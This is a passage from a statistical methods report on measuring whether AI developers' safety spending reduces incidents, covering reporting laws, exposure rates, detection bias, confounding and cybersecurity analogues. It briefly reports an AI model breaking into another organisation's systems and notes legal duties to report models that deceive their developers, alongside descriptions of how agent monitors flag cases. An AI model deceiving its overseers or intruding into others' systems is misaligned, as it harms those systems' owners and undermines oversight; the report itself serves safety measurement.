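Dates need similar care, because an incident may happen, be discovered and become public on different days. Reports of the self-driving car incidents that Abraham and colleagues studied arrived on average 170 days after the event. For deepfakes (fake images, audio or video made with AI), the median delay since 2021 was one day. When delays are long, the latest quarters look safer than they were, because some of their incidents have not reached the database yet. A developer that has just raised its safety spending will then appear to have improved, even if it has not. The analyst can leave out the latest quarters, or use past delays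 to estimate how many incidents are missing.

### Reports that the law requires

Laws that require developers to report incidents could fill some of these gaps. Mengesha et al. and Sidhu et al. describe the main laws, in the European Union, California and New York. The table combines their descriptions with the dates the duties take effect.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Applies from | Can outsiders see the reports? |
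|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Serious incidents | December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system | No duty to publish |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers | Serious incidents | August 2025 | No duty to publish |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | January 2026 | No duty to publish |
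| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents, as California defines them | January 2027 | No duty to publish |

The EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems in amendments that entered into force in July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment, so near misses do not count. For high-risk systems, providers have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and fifteen days to report other cases. These reports go to national authorities, while reports on general-purpose models go to the EU's AI Office, and nobody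 has a mandate to combine them.

SB 53 gives developers fifteen days to report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths or injuries that follow from a loss of control over a model or from unauthorised access to its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Developers must also report a model that deceives them in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if no harm results, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. A model that breaks into another organisation's systems without injuring anyone, as happened in the summer of 2026, would not clearly be reportable unless it had also deceived its developer in this way.

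These definitions suit emergency alerts to a government, but they will produce few reports for statistical work, and researchers may never see those reports. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports as of May 2026. For now, the changes in spending that the laws cause may be more useful to an analyst than the incidents reported under them. Voluntary access could provide better data sooner. Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators who will report incidents and have access to internal data comparable to what its own risk assessors have.

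### Turning counts into rates

Abraham and colleagues and Mengesha and colleagues, two teams with three authors in common, make the same objection to raw incident counts, which mix three quantities:

recorded incidents = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × detection rate.

Suppose a developer's recorded incidents rise from 10 to 30 in a year, while use of its systems quadruples and the detection rate rises by half. If the systems were as dangerous as before, we would expect 60 recorded incidents. The systems therefore cause half as many incidents per unit of use as before, even though the recorded count triples.

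Exposure should measure opportunities for the kind of incident under study. The number of monthly users may be adequate for harmful chatbot replies, but unauthorised access by AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, needs something closer to hours of agent activity. Developers hold such figures. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026, and that the company analysed more than a billion of their decisions that month. Outsiders rarely have comparable figures for customers' use and have to rely on proxies. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues used the number of stars that users had given eight software projects on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and halved each star's weight every 24 months.

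Plausible proxies for usage can give opposite trends in the incident rate. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express. That is a 14-fold increase, while its computing expenses grew 3.8-fold. If recorded incidents had grown fivefold over the same period, incidents per dollar of revenue would have fallen by 64%, but incidents per dollar of computing would have risen by 30%. Neither proxy is good, since revenue depends on prices and much of the computing power goes to research.

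Mengesha and colleagues suggest giving each estimate an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 means that the true value probably lies between half and twice the estimate. If the estimates of exposure before and after a spending increase each have a factor of 2, and their errors are independent, the ratio of the two exposures is uncertain by a factor of about 2.7 in either direction. Even a true halving of the incident rate could then go undetected, however many incidents the records contain. If the same proxy is wrong by the same proportion in both periods, the error cancels. When the plausible range for a quantity spans more than a factor of 100, Mengesha and colleagues recommend making no estimate.

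Dividing by exposure can also remove part of the effect an analyst wants to measure. According to Gan, Anthropic's filing describes delaying releases and limiting models' initial availability so that safety measures could keep pace. These decisions prevent incidents by reducing use, even if each hour of use is as dangerous as before. An analyst who wants the total effect should report both the change in exposure and the change in the rate.

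### A comparison with self-driving cars

California offers an unusual chance to compare news-based records with mandatory ones. Every company testing self-driving cars on the state's public roads must report each collision within ten days and its total autonomous miles every year. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AI Incident Database, which contained 75 self-driving incidents from July 2014 to February 2025.

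The two series overlap from January 2019. In that period, the database added zero to four incidents a month, while companies reported up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly numbers was only 0.123. Allowing for late news reports raised it to at most 0.199, and it was not statistically significant at any delay up to six months. The researchers also used each series separately to sort the months into six phases, such as rapid expansion. The two classifications agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. The kappa statistic, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.062.

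Some of this disagreement has causes other than biased reporting. The media series includes accidents outside California and accidents involving Teslas under human supervision, neither of which should be compared with the state's reports on autonomous tests. Small numbers also weaken a correlation. If there were 8 collisions a month on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and newspapers covered a random 7% of them, the expected correlation would be only about 0.44. The paper also gives the overlap as 85 months, although its stated dates span 74. Still, the observed correlation is low enough to make news reports a poor substitute for a full record, at least for month-to-month changes.

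Calculating an incident rate requires mileage data as well as a count of news stories. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of media-reported incidents was roughly flat, while incidents per million autonomous miles fell slightly. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that wider deployment, rather than growing danger, kept the count up. The fall could easily be due to chance (p = 0.274), so the data are also consistent with an unchanged rate.

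Researchers studying AI developers should look for an area where reporting is compulsory and somebody measures use, even if it covers only a fraction of the industry. A study based on news reports could easily mistake a change in press attention for an effect of safety spending. Larger developers are likely to have larger safety budgets, and their failures are likely to attract more attention.

### When safety spending finds more incidents

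Even when reporting is compulsory, a developer can report only the incidents it knows about, and part of its safety budget pays for finding them. Suppose extra spending reduces true incidents by 5% and raises the detection rate by 4%, for example from 50% to 52%. Recorded incidents then fall by only 1.2% (0.95 × 1.04 = 0.988), about a quarter of the real improvement. A 5.3% rise in the detection rate would hide the improvement completely, and a larger rise would make useful spending look harmful.

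The distortion is greatest when a developer starts out detecting a small share of its incidents. A developer that notices 97% of its incidents has little room to record more, but one that notices 10% could double its recorded incidents by noticing 20%. Automated monitoring seems to miss many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Mint reports that an automated system at Anthropic flags roughly 100,000 records of agent activity each week for further automated review, and that about 50 of the most serious cases go to human reviewers. Hiring more reviewers could increase the number of confirmed incidents even if the agents' behavior stayed the same.

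One remedy is to choose outcomes that somebody would notice however much the developer spent, such as a death or a widespread service failure, but these are rarer, so the estimate is less precise. Another remedy is to run the same version of a monitor over all the stored logs. In the example, if the new monitor finds 4% more incidents in old logs than the old monitor did, dividing 0.988 by 1.04 recovers the true factor of 0.95. This works only while the developer keeps its logs, and Sidhu and colleagues point out that storing users' data raises privacy concerns.

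Two independent sources of reports can also be used to estimate how many incidents both missed. Suppose monitors find 60 incidents and people report 40, with 20 on both lists. The monitors found half of the incidents that people reported. If they also found half of all incidents, there were 120 in total, and 40 are on neither list. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. The estimate is too low if some incidents are hard for both monitors and people to spot.

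### Feinstein's detection-controlled estimation

The economist Jonathan Feinstein developed a more general method around 1990, using records of safety inspections at American nuclear power plants. An inspector's report without a violation can mean that the plant followed the rules or that the inspector missed something. Feinstein's method, called detection-controlled estimation, models the two possibilities together. For each inspection,

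P(recorded violation) = P(violation) × P(detection if there is a violation).

The first probability depends on characteristics of the plant, and the second on characteristics of the inspector and the inspection. The probability of a clean report is 1 minus the product of the two. The analyst searches for the parameter values that make the observed violations and clean reports most likely.

In a simplified example, two inspectors visit similar plants, and the plants cannot predict which of them will come. One records violations on 30% of visits and the other on 15%. Since the plants are alike, the second inspector must be missing at least half of the violations. The comparison alone doesn't determine the true violation rate, which is 30% if the first inspector finds every violation and 50% if they find only 60%. To estimate that rate, the analyst has to assume a mathematical form for the probabilities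 of violation and detection, or know that some inspectors miss nothing. But the relative detection rate is enough to correct a comparison between high and low safety spending, because only the ratio of the two incident rates matters.

The basic version of the method assumes that every recorded violation is real, so false alarms would distort its estimates. It also needs a variable that affects detection but not violations, such as which inspector visits. Without one, the analyst can separate the probability of a violation from the probability of detecting it only by assuming a mathematical form for each, and different forms can give different answers. The analyst also has to specify how the unmeasured causes of violations are related to those of detection. The simplest assumption is that they are unrelated, which would be wrong if managers who break rules are also good at hiding it.

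Among AI developers, a particular monitoring upgrade might serve as the change of inspector, but a change in total safety spending cannot, because it affects both incidents and detection. Anthropic runs one monitor that screens agents' actions before they take effect and another that examines them afterwards. Upgrading the second comes closer to a change of inspector, because it initially changes only what the company knows, whereas upgrading the first would also prevent incidents. The timing of the upgrade must still be unrelated to danger, an assumption that fails if the company upgrades the monitor because it has become worried about its agents. The advantage also fades as engineers fix the problems that the monitor finds, since the upgrade then affects incidents too.

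Detection-controlled estimation also needs records of searches that found nothing. A public incident database contains no such records, so an analyst using it cannot tell a developer that searched thoroughly and found no incidents from one that never looked. The developer's logs of audits and monitoring runs are therefore as important as its list of incidents.

### Whether there are enough incidents

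Before choosing a method, an analyst should check that the records contain enough incidents for any method to work. The simplest check compares two groups with equal exposure, one with high safety spending and one with low. Assume for the moment that incidents are independent of one another, so that the number in each group follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare, unconnected events. Let *E*₁ and *E*₂ be the expected numbers of incidents in the two groups, and let *r* be the ratio of their incident rates. Statisticians work with the logarithm of the ratio, whose estimate has a variance of approximately

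1/*E*₁ + 1/*E*₂.

The usual standard is 80% power at the 5% significance level. It means that the study would detect a real effect of the assumed size four times out of five, and would report an effect one time in twenty if there were none. To meet it, the logarithm of *r* must be at least 2.8 standard errors away from zero, where 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 for the significance level and 0.84 for the power. With equal exposure *E*₂ is *r* × *E*₁, and solving for the total gives

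*E*₁ + *E*₂ = 7.85 × (1 + *r*)² ÷ (*r* × (ln *r*)²),

where 7.85 is the square of 2.8 before rounding.

| True reduction in the incident rate | Incidents needed in total |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 73 |
| 20% | about 640 |
| 10% | about 2,800 |
| 5% | about 11,900 |

The 73 incidents needed to detect a halving would include about 49 in the low-spending group and 24 in the high-spending group. The self-driving records, with 75 incidents in more than ten years, would barely be enough. Detecting a 20% reduction would require more than half as many incidents as the AI Incident Database had collected for all kinds of AI systems by October 2025. If incidents are detected imperfectly, the number needed can be out of reach. In the earlier example, where a true reduction of 5% appears as 1.2%, an analyst would need about 215,000 recorded incidents to detect the apparent reduction, and would still underestimate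 the true one.

Real incidents often come in clusters, because one flaw can cause several before anyone repairs it. If every flaw causes exactly five incidents, 100 recorded incidents contain only 20 independent events, and an analyst needs about 370 incidents to detect a halving. The number needed rises to about 600 if half of the flaws cause one incident and the other half cause nine, even though the average is still five. In general, the number needed is the number for independent incidents multiplied by the ratio of the count's variance to its mean, which equals 1 when incidents are independent. In their main deepfake analysis, Abraham and colleagues assumed a spread that implies a ratio of about 5 in a month with 2.9 incidents, the average.

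Differences between developers also limit what a study can detect, however many incidents it has. Suppose a typical developer's underlying risk differs from the average by a factor of about 1.6, which is a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale. With *n* developers in each group, this adds 0.25 × (2/*n*) to the variance. Detecting a halving requires a total variance of no more than 0.061, but with five developers in each group these differences alone add 0.10. With nine in each group, a study could detect a halving if it had about 800 incidents. Comparing each developer with its own past removes the stable part of these differences, so only the part that changes over time adds to the variance.

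## Which way the bias runs and how large it is

With enough incidents, an analyst might fit a line to incident rates against safety spending. Because of confounding, its slope mixes the effect of the spending with the effect of the danger that prompted the spending. A two-equation model shows the direction and possible size of the resulting bias.

### Spending and incidents as two equations

Let *R* be a system's underlying risk and *Y* its actual incident rate, both in incidents per million hours of use. Let *S* be safety spending on the system, in tens of millions of dollars. All three are differences from the average. The developer sets its spending first:

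*S* = *aR* + *u*.

Here *a* is the strength of the developer's response to risk, and *u* collects every other reason for spending more or less, such as a funding round that closes early or a slow year for hiring. The incident rate follows:

*Y* = *gR* − *bS* + *e*.

The number *g* converts risk into incidents, and equals 1 when both use the same units. The analyst wants to estimate *b*, the number of incidents per million hours that an extra $10 million prevents. The term *e* represents luck. The model assumes that *R*, *u* and *e* are unrelated to one another, and that $10 million prevents the same number of incidents on every system.

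The slope of a fitted line is the covariance of spending and incidents, a measure of how far they move together, divided by the variance of spending. Luck is unrelated to spending, so the covariance is *g* × Cov(*S*, *R*) − *b* × Var(*S*). Spending moves with risk only through *a*, so Cov(*S*, *R*) is *a* × Var(*R*). The variance of spending is *a*² × Var(*R*) + Var(*u*). Dividing gives

slope = −*b* + *g* × *a* × Var(*R*) ÷ (*a*² × Var(*R*) + Var(*u*)).

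The first term is the true effect, negative because spending prevents incidents. Everything after it is bias. The bias is positive whenever developers spend more on riskier systems and riskier systems cause more incidents, so it makes spending look less useful than it is. A shorter way to write it is

bias = (share of the variation in spending that follows risk) × *g*/*a*.

The fraction *g*/*a* is the amount of extra danger behind each $10 million that a developer adds because of risk.

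If *a* = 1, *g* = 1, *b* = 0.5, Var(*R*) = 1 and Var(*u*) = 0.5, then two thirds of the variation in spending follows risk, the bias is 0.67, and the slope is +0.17. Each extra $10 million prevents half an incident per million hours, but the fitted line rises by a sixth of an incident. If Var(*u*) is 3 instead, only a quarter of the variation follows risk and the slope is −0.25, which has the correct sign but is half the size of the true effect.

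| Response to risk (*a*) | Var(*u*) | Share of spending variation that follows risk | True effect | Slope of the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 25% | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 67% | −0.5 | +0.17 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 89% | −0.5 | −0.06 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 98% | −0.5 | −0.01 |

The bias grows and then shrinks as the developer's response to risk gets stronger. With Var(*u*) at 0.5, the slope is −0.30 when *a* is 0.1, peaks at +0.21 when *a* is about 0.7, and falls to −0.06 when *a* is 2. A developer that barely responds to risk creates little confounding, while one that responds very strongly spends so much on each dangerous system that it prevents most of the incidents the danger would have caused.

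### Why more records of the same kind do not help

In the running example, more data would make the analyst more confident in a slope with the wrong sign. If luck has a variance of 1, the 95% confidence interval for the slope would run from about −0.02 to +0.35 with 100 developer-quarters of data, and from +0.15 to +0.19 with 10,000.

A quite different world can produce the same records. In this world, safety spending does nothing (*b* = 0) and systems differ less in risk, with a variance of 0.25, while Var(*u*) is 1.25 and luck has a variance of 1.125. Spending and incidents then have the same variances as in the running example, 1.5 and 1.375, and the same covariance, 0.25. If all the quantities follow bell curves, a scatter plot of spending and incidents can't distinguish the two worlds, however many points it has. The analyst needs other information, such as a measure of the risk or a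 change in spending with a known cause.

### Friedman's thermostat

The developer with *a* = 2 spends an extra $20 million on a system that would otherwise cause one more incident than average, and this prevents exactly one incident. Incident rates then depend only on luck and the effect of *u*, not on underlying risk. As Var(*u*) approaches zero, so does the slope, and spending appears to have no effect even though it fully offsets the differences in risk. Underlying risk also appears not to matter, because risky and safe systems end up with the same incident rate.

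Economists call this Friedman's thermostat. In a house with a good thermostat, the boiler burns more fuel on cold days and the indoor temperature hardly changes, so fuel use and indoor temperature are uncorrelated. In *The Fed's Thermostat* (2003), Milton Friedman compared the US central bank since the mid-1980s to a thermostat. The velocity of money, roughly how often each dollar changes hands, climbed to nearly 20% above its trend by 1997 and then fell back. The bank held money growth to 3.2% a year during the climb and let it run at 7.5% during the fall, and inflation stayed low and fairly steady. Anyone who looked only at money and prices might have concluded that money growth could more than double without affecting inflation, the opposite of what Friedman believed. The economist Alan Walters had already made the statistical point in 1966, in a passage quoted in *The success of monetarism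 and the death of the correlation*. He observed that a perfectly successful authority would leave variation in the growth of money but none in the growth of income.

*Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* (2021) models the house as a set of linear equations and finds that a regression on both outdoor temperature and heating can recover the true effect of each. This requires the control to be imperfect, for example because the householder sometimes misreads the thermometer or sets the heating sloppily. The economist Nick Rowe is much less hopeful. In a passage quoted by Washington Monthly, he imagines a driver who presses the pedal on hills to hold a steady speed, and argues that a regression that includes the hills measures only the driver's forecast errors.

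The disagreement is about why safety spending changes when recorded risk doesn't. Random changes allow a fair test of the spending's effect, but the confounding returns if developers spend more because of a private worry that appears in no risk rating.

Random slips may also be too rare to learn much from. If the analyst could measure underlying risk perfectly, detecting the true effect of −0.5 at the usual 80% power would take about 63 developer-quarters when Var(*u*) is 0.5 and about 3,100 when it is 0.01.

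Safety spending probably rarely offsets risk completely. A developer that weighs costs against benefits will usually stop earlier, because the last few incidents tend to be the most expensive to prevent, and it can't offset a danger it has misjudged. A company rule that brings every model below the same risk ceiling before release would come closest to a thermostat. If a developer followed such a rule well, its records would be almost useless for judging whether its safety work was worth the money.

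### Incidents that trigger spending in the same quarter

So far the developer has responded to danger it could see in advance. Suppose instead that it foresees nothing and only reacts. Each extra incident per million hours prompts another $2 million of spending before the quarter ends, so *S* = *cY* + *u* with *c* = 0.2. Solving this together with the equation for incidents gives

slope = (*c* × *W* − *b* × Var(*u*)) ÷ (*c*² × *W* + Var(*u*)),

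where *W* is the variation in incidents that has nothing to do with spending. In the running example *W* is 2, half from underlying risk and half from luck. The slope is +0.26, so even this modest reaction is enough to reverse the sign.

Even with a perfect measure of underlying risk, *W* would fall only to 1 and the slope would be −0.09, still far from −0.5, because the developer reacts to bad luck as well as to danger. More precisely dated records would help more. Quarterly accounts would put OpenAI's July 2026 incident and the pause that followed it in the same row, whereas weekly records would let an analyst count only the effort that came before each incident. Ordinary confounding can remain even then, because effort that came before one incident may be a response to an earlier one with the same cause.

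### The quarter after a bad quarter

Comparing a developer with its own past introduces a bias that makes safety spending look more effective than it is. Suppose a developer averages 10 incidents a quarter, with random variation, and its managers raise the safety budget after any quarter with 14 or more. About one quarter in seven reaches that threshold, and those quarters average 15.4 incidents. The following quarter averages 10 even if the new money achieves nothing, so a before-and-after comparison would show a 35% fall. If the money prevented 20% of incidents, the apparent fall would be 48%.

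Statisticians call this regression to the mean. An extreme result is usually partly due to luck, and the luck is unlikely to repeat. Adding a comparison group removes the problem only if the other developers had an equally bad quarter and left their budgets unchanged. If no such developers exist, the analyst can use the year before the bad quarter as the baseline. This works if the quarter was bad by chance, but if the developer had just released a more dangerous model, the older figures understate the risk it faced, and the comparison will make the spending look less effective than it was.

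### Careful developers

Some developers are more cautious than others in everything they do. They spend more on safety, and they also turn away risky customers, test for longer and give their agents fewer permissions. An analyst who sees only the budget will credit it with the results of all these habits. Let *Q* be carefulness, on a scale with a variance of 1, let each unit of it add *k* to spending, and let it prevent *h* incidents by other means. The slope becomes

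−*b* + (*g* × *a* × Var(*R*) − *h* × *k* × Var(*Q*)) ÷ (*a*² × Var(*R*) + *k*² × Var(*Q*) + Var(*u*)).

If *h* and *k* are both 1 and developers ignore risk when they set budgets (*a* = 0), the slope is −1.17, more than twice the true effect. Competitive pressure biases the slope in the same direction.

With *a* = 1 the two biases cancel and the slope is exactly −0.5, but an analyst could not tell from the slope that they had cancelled. When carefulness varies between developers, a negative slope could appear even if spending had no effect. If the response to risk were the only source of bias, a negative slope would be a cautious estimate, because the true effect would be at least as large.

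### Judging which bias dominates

Four checks give a rough idea of the direction. They need dated records from several developers.

1. Recalculate the slope using only the spending that developers had committed before each quarter began. A large drop suggests that incidents were triggering spending within the quarter.
2. Regress spending on whatever the developer had recorded about risk when it set the budget. The share of variation that these records explain is a rough estimate of the share in the bias formula, and probably too low, because no developer writes down everything it worries about.
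3. Compare developers with one another, then compare each with its own past. Lasting differences in carefulness affect only the comparison between developers. If that slope is clearly more negative, carefulness is a likely reason.
4. Move the starting point of any before-and-after comparison back by several quarters. If the improvement shrinks, regression to the mean probably produced part of it.

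Closer monitoring pushes the slope upwards as well, so the analyst should correct for detection first.

The second check needs support from minutes, internal memos or interviews, because correlations alone are a poor guide to what decision-makers were responding to. *The Illusion of Stabilization Policy?* found that American money growth rose with past inflation and fell with past unemployment from 1959 to 1972, and did the reverse from 1973 to 1984. In the paper's theoretical model, a central bank concerned only with inflation could have produced either pattern, or any other, so the reversal doesn't establish that the bank changed its aims.

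### What studies of cybersecurity have found

Studies of AI developers are missing, a gap that the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also noted. Research on cybersecurity is a close substitute because firms choose their own defences, attractive targets have more reason to buy them, and many firms buy more after an attack.

Woods and Böhme, in *SoK*, a 2021 paper on measuring cyber risk, showed how simple statistics can link higher security spending, and even installing software updates, to more frequent break-ins. In their causal model, as von Skarczinski, Dreissigacker and Teuteberg (2022) summarise it in *More Security, less Harm?*, threats lead to harm, security weakens that effect, and a firm's attack surface and valuable assets strengthen it. Woods and Böhme report that when studies account for these other factors, security does help explain which organisations attackers compromise,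 especially if the studies measure security in several ways.

The threat each firm faces is the hard part to measure. Von Skarczinski and colleagues had interviews with 5,000 German firms but no adequate data on threats, so they used firm characteristics such as size as proxies. Their main analysis covers the 493 firms that could estimate the cost of a recent incident and gave complete answers. This sample suits their question of what makes an incident expensive, but it can't show whether security prevents incidents, because it excludes firms whose defences stopped every attack.

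Security Magazine's *Greater Hospital IT Security Doesn't Mean Fewer Cyberattacks* (2018) describes research led by Corey Angst of Notre Dame, which found that, contrary to predictions, American hospitals using more security systems did not have fewer breaches. In 2014, Eric Johnson and Juhee Kwon had separated hospital investments by timing and found that hospitals that invested before suffering a breach were less likely to have one later. We would expect this pattern if hospitals also spend more on security in response to breaches in the same period, although hospitals that invest early may also be more careful.

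*The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that attacks cause spending. In a ransomware attack, criminals typically lock a victim's data and demand payment. The researchers matched each of 102 American organisations that disclosed such an attack in 2019 or 2020 to a firm of similar size in the same industry with no known attack.

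| Average per firm | Attacked, 2018 | Not attacked, 2018 | Attacked, 2022 | Not attacked, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security products | 2.43 | 2.46 | 6.51 | 5.11 |
| Product categories covered, of 12 | 1.87 | 2.01 | 4.31 | 3.59 |
| Basic security functions covered, of 5 | 1.54 | 1.51 | 2.42 | 1.93 |

In 2018, the attacked firms and their matches owned almost the same number of security products. By 2022 the attacked firms owned 27% more, so a survey taken only in that year could have made the products look like a cause of attacks. Relative to their matches, the attacked firms added 0.86 categories and 0.47 functions, both statistically significant, and 1.5 products, which was not. The study is a working paper that counts products rather than spending, and some of the comparison firms may have been attacked without disclosing it. The similarity in 2018 also doesn't prove that security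 products are useless, because firms that expect attacks may buy more of them and so bring their risk down to average.

Results from a Canadian survey are ambiguous in the same way. *Digital Adoption and Cyber Security* (2025) used a method that selects the strongest predictors from a long list, and found that no single protective technology, such as anti-malware software or access controls, predicted whether a firm had an incident. Large firms were 5.7 percentage points more likely to have one. Firms with cyber insurance were 4.3 points less likely, though this result was significant only at the 10% level. Insurance doesn't stop attackers, so the insured firms may have been more careful, or their insurers may have insisted on better security.

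Gandal, Moore and colleagues, in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, tried to estimate both the effect and the bias from the same data. Israel's statistics office surveyed 2,500 firms in 2020 and 2021. Answering was compulsory, and 81% responded. The analysis covers the 993 firms that knew of a government guide to cyber defence issued in 2017. On average, these firms used 15 of the 20 security measures listed, and 46% had dealt with an attack in the previous year. In an ordinary regression that controls for size, industry and internet use, each additional measure is associated with a 2.3-percentage-point higher chance of an incident.

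To get around this, Gandal and colleagues used an instrument, something that changes security and is related to incidents only through that change. Their instrument was whether a firm said it had fully implemented the guide. Those firms used 1.24 more measures than similar firms, and their incident rate was about 5.8 points lower. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a reduction of 4.7 points per measure. If that is right, the bias in the ordinary regression is 7 points per measure, about one and a half times the size of the effect. The bias in the running example is one and a third times the effect, so its invented numbers are not extreme.

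The estimate is imprecise (p = 0.09), with a 95% interval from a reduction of about 10 points to an increase of about 1. The survey data also include attacks that a firm repelled, and only about a tenth of the affected firms reported any harm. The instrument raises a larger doubt. Gandal and colleagues treat full implementation as a sign of vigilance, and argue that vigilance affects incidents only through the measures a firm adopts. But a vigilant firm may also train its staff better, configure its software properly and respond to warnings faster. A yes-or-no list of measures would not capture these habits, and if they alone lower the incident rate by 5.8 points, the measures had no effect.

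Gandal and colleagues expect the error to run the other way. Some firms probably implemented the guide because an attack had frightened them. That would make implementation look less protective than it is, so the true effect would be larger than 4.7 points. Both explanations are plausible, and the survey can't be used to tell which is right because it doesn't record when each firm adopted its measures.

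## Adjusting for the risk the developer recorded

If a developer's files record its spending, its incidents and how dangerous it believed each system to be when it set the budget, an analyst can compare systems that the developer considered equally dangerous but gave different budgets. Statisticians call this adjustment, or controlling for a variable.

In an invented example, several developers rate 200 systems before release and then give each one a large or a small safety budget.

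| Rating | Budget | Systems | Systems with an incident within a year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Large | 80 | 16 | 20% |
| High risk | Small | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| Low risk | Large | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Low risk | Small | 80 | 8 | 10% |

Among systems with the same risk rating, those with large budgets had incidents half as often as those with small budgets. The extra money looks wasted if the ratings are ignored, because 80 of the 100 large budgets went to high-risk systems. Overall, 17% of the systems with large budgets had an incident, against 16% of those with small budgets.

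### Regression, matching and weighting

A regression on both the budget and the rating gives an estimated reduction of 12.5 percentage points, midway between the 20 points among high-risk systems and the 5 points among low-risk ones. Regression can easily adjust for many risk measures at once, but the analyst has to assume the shape of each measure's relationship with incidents, usually a straight line.

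Matching compares each large-budget system with a small-budget system that has the same rating, and averages the differences. The 80 high-risk systems with large budgets have to share 20 small-budget matches. Matching gives a reduction of 17 points rather than 12.5 because it estimates the effect on the systems that developers gave large budgets, and most of those were high-risk. Both figures are valid estimates, but of different effects, so the analyst should know which one the estimand calls for.

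Weighting gives more influence to systems whose budgets were unusual for their rating. A high-risk system had an 80% chance of a large budget, so each of the 80 that got one counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 systems, and each of the 20 that didn't counts as 1/0.2 = 5. For low-risk systems, those with large budgets count as 5 and the others as 1.25. Each budget group then represents 100 high-risk and 100 low-risk systems, and their incident rates are 12.5% and 25%. The 80% is a propensity score, which *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures* defines as the probability of exposure conditional on measured confounders. When there are too many risk measures to match on each one, analysts often match on this score instead.

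### What has to be true

All three methods rely on the same assumptions, which *An Introduction to G Methods* (Naimi, Cole and Kennedy, 2017) sets out for medical treatments. One is consistency, which means that the outcome recorded for a system with a large budget is the outcome that the budget under study would have produced. This assumption is doubtful if "large budget" covers very different activities.

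The most demanding assumption is exchangeability, or no unmeasured confounding. It requires that, among systems with the same recorded risk, those that received more money were not more or less prone to incidents for some other reason. Hernán, Brumback and Robins (2000), in *Marginal Structural Models to Estimate the Causal Effect of Zidovudine*, call this assumption untestable. Anthropic's staff moves in the spring of 2026 show how it could fail. The security team's worries prompted the moves, and an analyst who had only the capability scores of Anthropic's models would have missed those worries.

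It therefore helps to ask staff why two equally rated systems received different budgets. The comparison is probably fair if the reason was a late funding round or a specialist's resignation, but it isn't fair if managers had a bad feeling about one of the systems.

The last assumption, positivity, requires some systems with large budgets and some with small ones at every level of recorded risk. An analyst can check this by tabulating budgets by risk level. Safety frameworks make the assumption harder to satisfy. If a company gave every model at its highest risk level the same safeguards, there would be no lightly protected model at that level to compare. A regression would still produce an estimate for that level by extrapolating from less dangerous models. It is safer to drop the level and say that the estimate doesn't apply to it.

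The more strictly a developer follows its own risk ratings when setting budgets, the more plausible exchangeability becomes, because hidden reasons have less influence on spending. But positivity becomes less plausible, because there are fewer cases with the same rating but different budgets to compare.

### An imperfect measure of risk

In the running example, an extra $10 million truly prevents 0.5 incidents per million hours, but the plain slope is +0.17. Suppose the analyst has a risk proxy equal to underlying risk *R* plus random noise, and adds it to the regression. The bias formula still applies, except that the variance of *R* gives way to *V*, the variance that remains among systems with the same proxy value:

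estimate = −*b* + *g* × *a* × *V* ÷ (*a*² × *V* + Var(*u*)).

Var(*R*) is 1 and the noise variance is *N*, so *V* equals *N* ÷ (1 + *N*). As before, *a* and *g* are 1, and *b* and Var(*u*) are 0.5.

| Noise variance | Correlation of proxy with risk | Remaining variance of risk (*V*) | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect proxy) | 1 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.05 | −0.41 |
| 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.20 | −0.21 |
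| 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.80 | +0.12 |
| No proxy | – | 1 | +0.17 |

Here, even a proxy that has a correlation of 0.89 with the danger recovers less than half of the true effect, because spending still responds to the part of the danger that the proxy misses. To estimate the effect to within 10%, the analyst needs a proxy with a correlation of about 0.99.

If the response to risk is the only source of bias, every proxy in the table moves the estimate towards −0.5 without passing it, so the adjusted estimate understates the benefit. If adding a crude proxy moves the estimate a lot, a better one would probably move it further. Sensitivity analysis quantifies this reasoning.

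Averaging several proxies reduces only the noise they don't share. Four proxies with independent errors and a noise variance of 1 each are as good as one with a variance of 0.25, and averaging them improves the estimate from 0 to −0.21. If half of each proxy's noise variance comes from a blind spot that all four share, the estimate improves only to −0.07.

The analysis so far assumes that the developer responds to the true risk and the analyst sees an inaccurate measure of it. If the developer instead sets its budget from the rating in its files, adjusting for that rating gives exactly −0.5, however inaccurate the rating is, because spending on systems with the same rating then differs only for reasons unrelated to danger. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2020) uses causal diagrams to show more generally that a variable can remove confounding without being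 a common cause, if it lies on the path from an unobserved cause to the treatment.

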